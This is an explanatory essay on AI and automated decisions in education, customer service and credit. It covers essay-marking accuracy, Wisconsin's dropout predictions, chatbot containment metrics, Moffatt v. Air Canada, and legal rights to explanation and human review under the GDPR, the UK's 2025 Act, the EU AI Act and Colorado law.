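Agreement on the band is easy to understand but can make a marker look better than it is. If 60% of the essays at some university deserved a 2:1, software that gave every essay a 2:1 would be right 60% of the time but useless, with a kappa of 0. University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* suggests that agreement was highest at Cambridge because marks there varied least. That may explain the first column, but it explains the last column less well, because a narrow range of marks usually makes it harder to put essays in the right order. The kind of work may matter too, since the Cambridge essays all came from supervised exams and the Manchester ones were all coursework.

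All three models gave marks that were too close to the middle. On average, they gave several marks too few to an essay that examiners had marked at 75, and several too many to one marked at 50. Some of this would happen with a second human examiner, because essays with very high marks have, on average, had some luck with the first marker, like the top scorers in the scholarship example. But a second examiner's marks would normally be spread about as widely as the first's, while the spread of the AI marks was 47% to 82% of the examiners', depending on the model and the university. A university could rescale the AI marks to widen their spread, but this would also enlarge the errors.

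The models also gave somewhat higher marks to essays that were longer, had more complex sentences or used a wider range of words. These features made almost no difference to the human marks. The effects were small, but they would give students a reason to pad their essays.

AI appeals to universities as a way to make marking cheaper and more consistent. Students want marks that depend on the quality of their arguments, and many also want a person to read their work, as they may reasonably do after spending three weeks on an essay. In OpRaise's focus groups, some students said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work, even though participants struggled to tell AI feedback from a lecturer's when both were the same length.

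### Human markers disagree too

A defender of AI marking can reply that examiners are a weak standard for judging it. In 2018 Ofqual estimated that students in England received the grade a senior examiner would have given them about 96% of the time in mathematics but only 52% of the time in English language and literature combined. Two years later Ofqual's acting head told MPs that exam grades were reliable "to one grade either way". OpRaise itself notes that two people marking the same essays often agree only moderately, and that the AI came close to that level at Cambridge. The models were also far more consistent with themselves, giving identical marks between 84% and 99% of the time when they marked 100 essays repeatedly over five days.

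This is a good argument against treating the examiner's mark as the truth, but a weaker one for replacing the examiner, because random errors mostly cancel out over a degree and consistent errors remain. Suppose a student's marks depend on 16 essays, and different examiners are each off by about 5 marks at random. The student's average is off by only about 1.25 marks (5/√16). If software instead takes 4 marks off every strong essay, a student who deserves an average of 72 graduates with 68 and misses a First. Examiners have shared biases too, but a student usually has many examiners, while a university might well use one model for everyone. Marking the essay again with that model would nearly always produce the same number.

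Combining models helps less than one might hope because they agreed with each other more than with the examiners. OpRaise makes the more promising suggestion that AI mark essays alongside the examiner, and that an essay go to another person when the two marks are far apart. This would use the software's consistency to catch human error without letting the software set the mark.

The agreement figures may already be out of date, because developers have released stronger models since the test. The essays also came from volunteers in a single subject. A university that wants to use a newer model would need to repeat the test on its own students' essays and check the results for the best and worst essays separately, because an average could hide the errors that determine who gets a First and who fails.

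### Predicting who will drop out

Some school software predicts which students will drop out. Wisconsin ran one of the longest-lived examples, the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), from 2012 to 2023. The state's Department of Public Instruction built it to find students who needed extra support while there was still time to give it. DEWS scored every public middle school student using more than 40 pieces of information, including test results, absences, family income and race, and sorted them into low, moderate and high risk.

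*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used nearly ten years of the state's data to check both the predictions and their effect. The predictions were good. About 97% of the pupils labelled low risk finished high school on time, compared with 70% of those labelled high risk.

Those figures also mean that most pupils labeled high-risk graduated on time. The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) reports that the predictions were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time, and more often for Black and Hispanic students than for White ones. The label does identify a group at high risk, since 30% of these pupils fail to graduate on time compared with about 10% statewide, but it is still a poor description of any one pupil.

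To find out whether the system helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils who scored just above the high-risk threshold with pupils who scored just below it. The two groups should have been nearly identical apart from the label and any help that came with it. Being labelled high risk appeared to raise the chance of graduating on time by 5%, but the confidence interval ran from −2% to 12%, so the label may have had no effect. Experiments elsewhere have been no more encouraging. A US government trial in 73 schools found that early warning systems slightly reduced chronic absence within a year but did not affect suspensions or the share of students with low grades.

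One likely reason is that a score doesn't show how to help a student. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that Wisconsin never told schools what to do about a high score and kept no systematic record of what they did. After a decade, the state could tell how well it had predicted dropout, but not which kinds of help had worked.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin hardly needed individual scores. Its districts are so segregated by income and race that facts about a pupil's school and district predict dropout almost as well as facts about the pupil. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Adding individual details made the predictions slightly more accurate, but this would rarely have changed how much the help benefited pupils.

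Suppose a mentoring programme has 100 places and raises the chance of graduating by 10 percentage points for any pupil whose risk of dropping out is at least 20%. Choosing pupils by individual risk scores might reach 100 pupils with an average risk of 35%. Offering the places at the worst-off schools might reach 100 pupils with an average risk of 30%. The individual scores are more accurate, but if everyone chosen has a risk of at least 20%, both methods produce ten extra graduates.

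The argument depends on the help working about equally well for everyone above the line. If mentoring did most for the pupils at greatest risk, better scores would be more useful. Choosing by school would also miss pupils who struggle at prosperous schools. Perdomo and colleagues warn that the result may not hold in places with a different pattern of segregation, such as New York City. But they make a strong case that Wisconsin's problem was a shortage of well-resourced schools, which a more accurate list of pupils does not fix.

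The system was also not accountable to the students it scored. Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, two Black students at a high school near Milwaukee, learned of it only when a reporter from The Markup contacted them. Newton, who had three jobs and was earning college credits in high school, thought the state should focus on helping students who needed a home or other basic support. The state removed the scores from schools' dashboards in October 2023, after The Markup published its investigation.

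## What do customer service systems aim at, and what can a customer do?

Wisconsin scored its pupils without their knowledge, but customers who ask a chatbot for help usually know they are using one and soon find out whether it is any use. The company may know less than they do, because the figures it watches often look the same whether a customer got help or gave up.

### Counting people who give up

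Companies often judge automated customer service by its containment rate, the share of contacts that end without the customer reaching a person. Contained contacts cost companies little, and many customers would rather get an instant answer than wait for an employee. But a customer who gives up and closes the chat also counts as a success by this measure.

Suppose 1,000 customers contact an airline's chatbot, each with one problem.

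| What happens | Customers | Contained | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot solves the problem | 400 | Yes | Yes |
| The chatbot gives a wrong answer, which the customer believes | 150 | Yes | No |
| The customer gives up | 250 | Yes | No |
| The chatbot transfers the customer, and staff solve the problem | 160 | No | Yes |
| The chatbot transfers the customer, but staff can't solve the problem | 40 | No | No |

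The containment rate is 80%, but the chatbot has solved only 40% of the problems, and the airline as a whole has solved 56%. If the airline makes the transfer button harder to find, and half of the 200 customers who would have reached staff give up, containment rises to 90% but the share of problems the airline solves falls to 48%.

The airline could find some of the failures by counting repeat contacts. Suppose 160 of the 400 customers whom the chatbot failed come back within two weeks. Anyone who links a customer's two contacts can see that the first one didn't work. But the airline counts each contact separately when it calculates the containment rate, so a customer who tries three times and gives up each time counts as three successes. If the chatbot contains all 160 second attempts, the rate rises to 83% (960 of 1,160).

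That leaves 240 customers who don't come back. To find them, the airline would have to contact a random sample of everyone whose chat ended without a transfer, including those who left halfway through, a week or two later and ask whether they had solved the problem and how. Some will have found the answer on the website, which shouldn't count as a failure. Others will wrongly believe their problem is solved, so the airline should also check its own records, for instance to see whether it paid the refund.

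A satisfaction score is a poor substitute if the survey appears when the chat ends. Suppose 200 of the 800 contained customers answer it: 120 whom the chatbot helped, 50 whom it misled and 30 who gave up. If 110, 45 and 3 of them, respectively, are satisfied, the score is 79%. The misled customers are nearly as satisfied as those the chatbot helped because they haven't yet tried to claim the refund.

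Handling time, the average time an employee spends on a contact, can mislead whether it falls or rises. Staff who must keep it low have a reason to end difficult calls early. It can also rise when nobody is working more slowly. If 600 easy calls take 4 minutes each and 400 hard ones take 12, the average is 7.2 minutes. If a chatbot then takes all the easy calls, the average for staff rises to 12.

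### Do AI agents solve the problem?

The most rigorous evidence of a benefit concerns AI that advises staff. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 support agents at a company that gave them an AI assistant at different times. The assistant suggested replies during chats, which agents could use or ignore. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour. Less experienced agents gained most, while the best agents worked slightly faster but slightly less well. Customers were more polite and asked for a manager less often. Problems resolved per hour is a measure much closer to what customers want than containment is, because it counts only problems that agents resolved.

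An AI system that works alone has a harder job. In *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), Huang and colleagues at Salesforce, a company that sells such systems, tested AI agents on simulated sales and customer service tasks. The leading agents completed about 58% of tasks when the first message contained everything they needed, but about 35% when they had to ask questions. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these percentages are out of date. But real customers often leave something out, so a company testing a newer model should still include incomplete requests.

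The software company Qualtrics surveyed more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries and reported in October 2025 that nearly one in five of those who had used AI for customer service got no benefit from it. Most therefore got some benefit, though not necessarily a solution to their problem. A company could better measure how well its chatbot solves problems by randomly assigning customers to the chatbot or to staff and checking two weeks later whose problems were solved, but it would have little reason to publish the result if the chatbot did worse.

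### Two companies that changed course

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. According to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union called this "an outright lie". TechRadar's *Now that's an embarassing U-turn* quotes the union as saying that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones.

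On 21 August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised to the employees. It said its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", according to Cootamundra Herald's *Commonwealth Bank reverses AI chatbot job cuts, admits error*. This vague explanation doesn't settle the dispute over the figures. Both sides could be right, since a bot can keep 2,000 callers a week away from staff while other calls increase by more. The union credited the reversal to weeks of pressure from workers, according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*. The staff were in a good position to dispute the number because they were answering the calls, unlike a customer who had hung up on the bot.

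In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 agents, with satisfaction scores as good as theirs and 25% fewer repeat enquiries. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It had made this mistake even though it tracked satisfaction and repeat enquiries, which are better measures than a containment rate.

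### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A customer who loses money because of a chatbot's mistake may have to seek a remedy outside the company. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about the airline's reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it would not consider applications after travel. Moffatt also telephoned an employee, who estimated the reduced fare at about $380 each way. There is no evidence that they discussed when to apply.

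Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for CA$794.98 and a return ticket for CA$845.38, and applied for the refund on 17 November. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat, and an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a CA$200 coupon but no refund.

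Air Canada argued before the tribunal that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure and could have found the right rule through the link. It also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal summarized the second argument as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", and tribunal member Christopher Rivers called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

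To win, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found all of this proved. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The airline had to pay $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 for the tribunal's fees, $812.02 in all. (Rivers seems to have made two slips of $10 in working out the damages, both at Moffatt's expense. His itemised figures add up to $670.88.)

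The ruling settled Moffatt's claim, and a court could have enforced it, but it doesn't bind courts. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, and the legal academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case from the documents without a hearing. The airline said its contract terms protected it but never produced them, so the case doesn't show whether such terms would protect a company. It also doesn't make a company liable for every wrong answer, since another customer might have had good reason to doubt the chatbot or might have lost nothing.

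Moffatt's case is still a complete example of accountability in Bovens's sense. But the ruling came almost 15 months after the first application, and most people would probably have accepted the coupon.

### A right to reach a person

Moffatt did reach employees, who could see the mistake but didn't refund the money. Lawmakers have still focused on making a person easier to reach. Spain has gone furthest, with Law 10/2025, published in December 2025 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025). It covers basic services such as water, energy, transport and post, whatever the size of the company. It also covers other businesses that sell mainly to consumers if they have at least 250 employees, a turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. Banks and telecoms companies mainly follow their own sectors' rules.

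Companies covered by the law may not make a bot the only way to get help. A customer must be able to ask for a person at any point, and a dissatisfied customer can ask for a supervisor. To prevent misleading metrics, the law counts a call as answered only if the caller could explain the problem and ask for a person, and it prohibits companies from sending a satisfaction survey before they have resolved the matter. A company must also publish an evaluation of its service every year, with an outside audit, and in a dispute it must prove that it complied.

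The law's main target is that companies answer 95% of requests for a person in under three minutes "on average", which still allows long waits. If 90 out of 100 customers wait one minute and five wait half an hour, the average for those 95 is about two and a half minutes, and on a literal reading there is no limit for the other five. The law also can't guarantee that the person who answers has the power to fix anything, although companies must give specific reasons for a refusal. Nobody yet knows how well the law works, because companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, according to El Derecho's *Ley 10/2025 de atención a la clientela* (2026).

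The European Union has a narrower right. According to the European Parliament's summary of a 2023 directive, consumers who use a chatbot or automated adviser when buying financial services at a distance can ask for human intervention to help them understand what the contract would mean for them. National rules under the directive have applied since 19 June 2026. Ireland's version, described in Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026), lets consumers speak to a person instead of an AI chatbot when they buy. Because the right applies at purchase, it helps someone taking out a loan more than someone whose card has stopped working.

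On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a broader Digital Fairness Act. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act would forbid traders to design online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. A regulator might read that ban as covering a company that hides its transfer button. The act is still only a proposal, however. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to take positions, and the act would apply only a year after it entered into force.

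A US bill, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and, on request, transfer them immediately to a person in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce it, according to congress.wiki's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*. The bill has a sponsor from each party, but the last action listed in GovInfo's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) is its referral to a Senate committee on 29 July 2025. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

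The bill is also meant to protect American jobs, so it requires the person to be in the United States. A customer with a billing error may not care where the person is. Mitchell (2025), in *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support*, reports warnings from industry analysts that the bill could create more problems than it solves. Cost is a fair concern, because in the airline example staff would handle three times as many contacts if all 400 customers the chatbot failed to help asked for a person. But those customers already have unsolved problems, and at present they bear the consequences themselves.

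### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders have a duty to explain why they refuse credit, which would be useful in many other businesses. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must state the specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. These must be the main reasons that actually led to the decision. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

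Suppose a lender requires a score of 620 and an applicant gets 590. Compared with people who barely pass, she loses 25 points for a credit card near its limit and 15 for two late payments, and gains 10 for years in the same job. The lender must tell her about the card and the late payments. She can pay down the card or, if the late payments weren't hers, dispute them. When a refusal relies on a credit report, a separate law entitles her to a free copy and lets her challenge errors in it.

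Reasons are harder to extract from a complicated model. If late payments count heavily only when a card is near its limit, there is no single correct way to divide the lost points between the late payments and the high balance, and two methods of explaining the same refusal may put different reasons first. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) told lenders in 2022 that they could not lawfully use an algorithm if it was too complex for them to give specific reasons for its decisions. In 2023 it added that lenders may not simply tick the nearest reason on a standard form. If somebody's purchases counted against them, for example, "purchasing history" would be too vague.

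An agency can withdraw guidance like this, but only Congress can repeal the duty to give reasons. The revision of Regulation B that the CFPB proposed in November 2025 concerned discrimination and would not remove that duty. Enforcement is weaker, since the CFPB dropped many of its cases against companies in 2025 and the administration tried to dismiss most of the bureau's staff. Applicants can still sue for their losses and for up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

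The duty doesn't require a lender to reconsider, and a true reason may be something the applicant can't change. But the reason gives her something to question, which the insurer didn't give the woman with the broken hip. The duty also affects what lenders can build, because they have to think about explanations before they choose a model.

### Can't customers simply go elsewhere?

Some people see little need for any of these rights where companies compete. A company that traps its customers with a useless chatbot will lose them, and one that employs more people than customers want will have to charge more. Klarna changed course without a law requiring it. Some customers would also accept a chatbot for a lower price.

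The argument works when leaving is easy and the company notices why people leave. Suppose a broadband company earns $100 a year from a customer who would otherwise stay three more years, and passing a failed chat to an employee costs $8. If giving up makes the customer 10 percentage points more likely to leave, the company loses $30 on average by not passing the chat on. If customers have almost no other provider and giving up makes them only 2 points more likely to leave, the company loses $6, so it saves money by letting them give up. Even in the first case, managers who look only at containment won't see the $30 loss.

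Complaints seem to matter most where customers have little choice. In *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty* (2021), the economists Joshua Gans, Avi Goldfarb and Mara Lederman studied tweets to large US airlines. People tweeted more when flights ran late, especially in markets where the airline operated a large share of the flights. Airlines were also more likely to reply to customers in those markets. This fits Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice, since customers with alternatives can leave without complaining. It also suggests that dominant companies don't always ignore complaints, although a reply doesn't necessarily mean the customer got a refund.

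Competition is much less help to someone who has already lost money. Switching to another airline would not have got Moffatt's money back from Air Canada. People also choose an airline by its fares and timetable, and few test its chatbot on refund rules first. A refused borrower can apply to another lender, but that lender may rely on the same credit file, and without reasons for the refusal the borrower can't tell whether a second application is worth making.

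Competition is a fair argument against requiring every small shop to have a person answer the phone, and Spain's law largely exempts small shops. But it is a weak reason to deny customers a way to challenge a wrong answer or a refusal, particularly when the company supplies their water or electricity.

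## What legal rights are there to an explanation and a human decision?

A borrower who is refused credit in the United States can demand reasons, but a student or a patient can't use that rule. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is broader and covers decisions that computers make in any sector.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

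An organisation may still make such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records, the organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Where the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, can put their own case and can contest the decision. The request goes to the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which is usually the deployer. If the controller refuses the request, the person can complain to the national data protection authority or sue, and can claim compensation for harm. But the person has no right to a different result, so an employee may look at the file and confirm the original decision.

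Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might hope to avoid it by having an employee approve each decision with a click. European data protection authorities have said that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, but a student or patient seldom knows whether the employee actually reviewed the decision.

### SCHUFA and the score that decides

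The German company SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called "OQ" in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but said that the factors and their weights were a trade secret and that its customers made the actual decisions.

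That last point would have left OQ with nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing, and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It ruled that producing a score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court added that Article 22 is a prohibition, so an organisation needs one of the three justifications even if nobody objects.

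The ruling rests on the German court's factual finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. The CJEU set no percentage, and a percentage would be hard to interpret. If a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with a low score, its staff may simply be following the score, or they may have studied each file and reached the same conclusion. To tell which, a court would need to know how long staff spent on each file, what else they looked at, and what happened to those who disagreed with the score. The patients' lawyers in the UnitedHealth case are seeking much the same evidence.

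The ruling's scope is also unclear. OQ faced two companies, each of which could say the other was responsible. A university that runs its own marking software controls both the score and the decision, so the gap that worried the court doesn't arise in the same way. A student would have to argue directly that the lecturer's part was a formality.

### What an explanation must contain

In the case behind the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone operator refused a customer, "CK", a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet indicated that she could not afford it. The company told her only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the score it showed her suggested that her credit was very good. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the company had not told her enough. But the city of Vienna, which had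 to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had complied, although it had told her nothing more.

CK went back to court. A court-appointed expert thought the company should disclose the mathematical formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the company's account was true.

By contrast, the CJEU held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision works and of its result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must describe the procedure and principles the company actually applied. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. A system's complexity does not relieve the company of its duty to explain. For a credit score, it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the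 result.

This last suggestion could be very useful. Suppose marking software gives an essay 58 when the student needed 60, and the university tells her that 300 more words would have brought the mark to 60. She now has an excellent ground for complaint, whereas the software's formula might have meant nothing to her. But a stronger conclusion might also have earned her the two marks. Both explanations would be true, and a university that could choose between them would probably mention the conclusion, because that gives her less reason to complain.

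A company that claims a trade secret must now show the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. In the dispute over Medicaid budgets in Idaho, the state had blocked any explanation by claiming a trade secret. A European authority could examine such a formula even if the people whose budgets it set were not allowed to see it.

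CK had won her first court case more than five years before this ruling, and the Vienna court still had to apply it.

### The United Kingdom's new rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since rewritten Article 22. That section has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

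A British organisation now needs a special justification for an automated decision only if the decision uses sensitive data such as health records. Otherwise it may go ahead, provided that it tells people about significant automated decisions and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British student whose grade was decided by software can therefore usually object only to the grade, whereas an EU student can object that the university had no right to let software decide it.

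The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement". Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, which could widen or narrow the right considerably without a new Act.

The regulator, the ICO, has proposed a fairly demanding test. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft on automated decision-making (ADM), the person involved should

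- review the decision before it takes effect, while it can still change
- have the authority to alter it
- understand the system's logic and limitations
- consider the relevant information about the case.

They should do this for every decision. If a lecturer checks one essay in ten, the marks for the other nine are still solely automated. The draft lists grades and access to medical treatment among the matters where a decision may be significant. It also distinguishes a judgement about a person from a simple rule that staff have set in advance. Software that deducts five marks from every late essay would probably be applying a decision the university had already made.

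In November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". Deployers seem to need that guidance. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that when the regulator looked at recruitment, many employers said their software only supported human decisions, but the evidence suggested there was often no meaningful human involvement. An employer that makes this mistake won't tell applicants that they can ask for a human decision.

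Since 19 June 2026, organisations have also had to follow new statutory rules on handling data protection complaints, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. Anyone still dissatisfied can go to the ICO, but this may not achieve much. In Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026), critics accuse the ICO of ignoring thousands of complaints and compare its new way of sorting them to a "digital bin". These critics were threatening legal action, so they present one side of the argument.

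### The EU's AI Act

The GDPR regulates the use of personal data, while the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems. Most of the Act's duties apply to "high-risk" uses. Annex III lists many of these uses, and people affected by them get four kinds of protection.

*Notice.* A deployer must tell people that it is using a listed system to make decisions about them or to help make them.

Before first using a listed system, public bodies and private providers of public services must do an impact assessment that covers whom the system could harm, how people will oversee it and how anyone can complain. Companies that use AI for credit scoring, or to price life and health insurance, must do the same. All of them must send the results to a regulator, but affected people have no right to take part in the assessment.

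*Complaint.* Anyone who believes somebody has broken the Act can complain to the national market surveillance authority. The authority must take complaints into account in its work but doesn't have to settle individual cases.

If a decision significantly affects a person and they think it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer to explain the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in it. This right covers decisions that a human makes based on the system's output, so it applies in many cases where Article 22 of the GDPR does not. It doesn't entitle the person to have the decision reconsidered.

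In education, the list covers software that decides admissions, evaluates what students have learned, determines what level of education someone can have, or watches for cheating during tests. Essay marking is clearly included. A tutor that assesses students to choose their next problem, like the one in Taipei, is probably included too, because the Act includes evaluations used to steer learning. An assistant that writes worksheets for teachers is not included. Dropout prediction isn't named, and whether the Act covers it may depend on how the school uses the score.

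In healthcare, the list includes systems that public authorities use to grant or withdraw healthcare benefits, systems that sort emergency patients, and systems that price health insurance. As worded, it doesn't include a private insurer's decision on whether to pay for a particular treatment. AI that reads X-rays usually counts as high-risk by another route, because an outside body has to check it as a medical device. Its developer must meet requirements on matters such as data and human oversight, but the patient doesn't get the rights to notice and explanation, which apply only to listed uses. Software that only makes a hospital more efficient may not be high-risk.

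Listed systems are also exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work. The developer decides whether this is the case. It must document its reasons and register the system, and the authorities can ask to see the assessment. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people.

Most of this has not started. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

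| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Most of the Act, including complaints | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as marking and public healthcare benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The right to an explanation is in a part of the Act that already applies, but it depends on the high-risk rules, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027. Even then, those rules generally won't cover systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

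The EU's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act asks too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU has only gained time. A student whose university marks essays with AI must wait another 16 months for a right to know how the software affected her mark.

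### Colorado and the federal government

The United States has no general law of this kind. Colorado came closest in 2024, with an act on the use of AI in important decisions, including those about education, healthcare and insurance. It would have entitled people who received an unfavourable decision to the main reasons for it, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Only the state's attorney general could have enforced the act.

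That act never took full effect. Lawmakers first moved its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, Senate Bill 26-189. The new law is due to apply from 1 January 2027, though that date could also move. It keeps the rights to get an explanation and to correct data, but requires human review only as far as is commercially reasonable. It again leaves enforcement to the attorney general, so a student who gets no answer can report the university but can't sue under the law.

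The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and he criticised Colorado's act by name in the order. But a president can't repeal a state law by order. Congress could override such laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state regulation, and Congress has not passed one since.

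### One student and one patient

Suppose marking software gives a student's final dissertation 58, two marks short of the grade she needs for a master's course, and a lecturer signs the mark sheet. If he approved 60 dissertations in ten minutes, the decision was effectively solely automated. It was his decision if he read her dissertation, considered the software's mark and was free to change it.

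The same question would arise if the woman with the broken hip lived in Europe. A doctor at her insurer signs the letter that ends her cover on day 17, after either studying her case or simply accepting the forecast.

| Rule | The human only signs | The human really decides |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The deployer needs a justification, and a stricter one for the patient's health data. Both can normally demand human intervention and contest the result. | No right under Article 22 |
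| UK rules | Both can demand human intervention and contest the result. Using the patient's health data also needs a special justification. | No right under these rules |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The student can get an explanation. The patient can if her insurer is a public body or acts for one. | The same |

The student would also have to show that the mark affected her significantly. That should be easy if a dissertation mark lost her a place on a course, but harder if the mark was for one essay among 16.

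Neither of them can tell which column she is in. The GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that they comply, and the ICO's draft tells them to record how a human took part in each decision. A student could ask for that record, and a university without one would find it hard to argue that the lecturer had really decided. If the lecturer read the dissertation but judged it badly, these laws don't help the student, and she has to use the university's appeal procedure.

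The patient's problem is more urgent because she has only two days. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has a month to answer a request, or up to three if the request is complicated. Living in Colorado wouldn't help her much either. If she had a Medicare Advantage plan, federal Medicare law would probably override the state's rules, and she would depend on Medicare's separate appeals.

### Does the decision-maker have to be human?

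These laws treat a human decision as the safeguard, but legal scholars disagree about whether it is one. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that people need an individual right to challenge AI decisions. They model it on due process, the principle that a government must give people a fair hearing before it takes away something important. US proposals had concentrated on controlling systems in advance, through measures such as audits and impact assessments, and Kaminski and Urban want to add the right to contest to these measures.

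A person who challenges a decision can bring in facts that the system never had. An audit could show that an insurer's forecasts were accurate on average, but it would not reveal that one patient has to climb the stairs to bed. At a hearing, someone also takes her account seriously, which people seem to value for its own sake. The job seekers whom Wang and colleagues surveyed wanted an appeal nearly as much when the system made few errors as when it made many.

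Aziz Huq, another American law professor, had argued a year earlier, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), that none of the usual arguments justifies a general right to have a human decide. People make mistakes too, and their reasoning can be as hard to inspect as a machine's. A person who insists on a human may get a slower and less accurate decision. Huq usually prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which a court could enforce. Calibration means that predicted probabilities match actual rates, so if software gives 100 students a 20% chance of failing, about 20 of them should fail.

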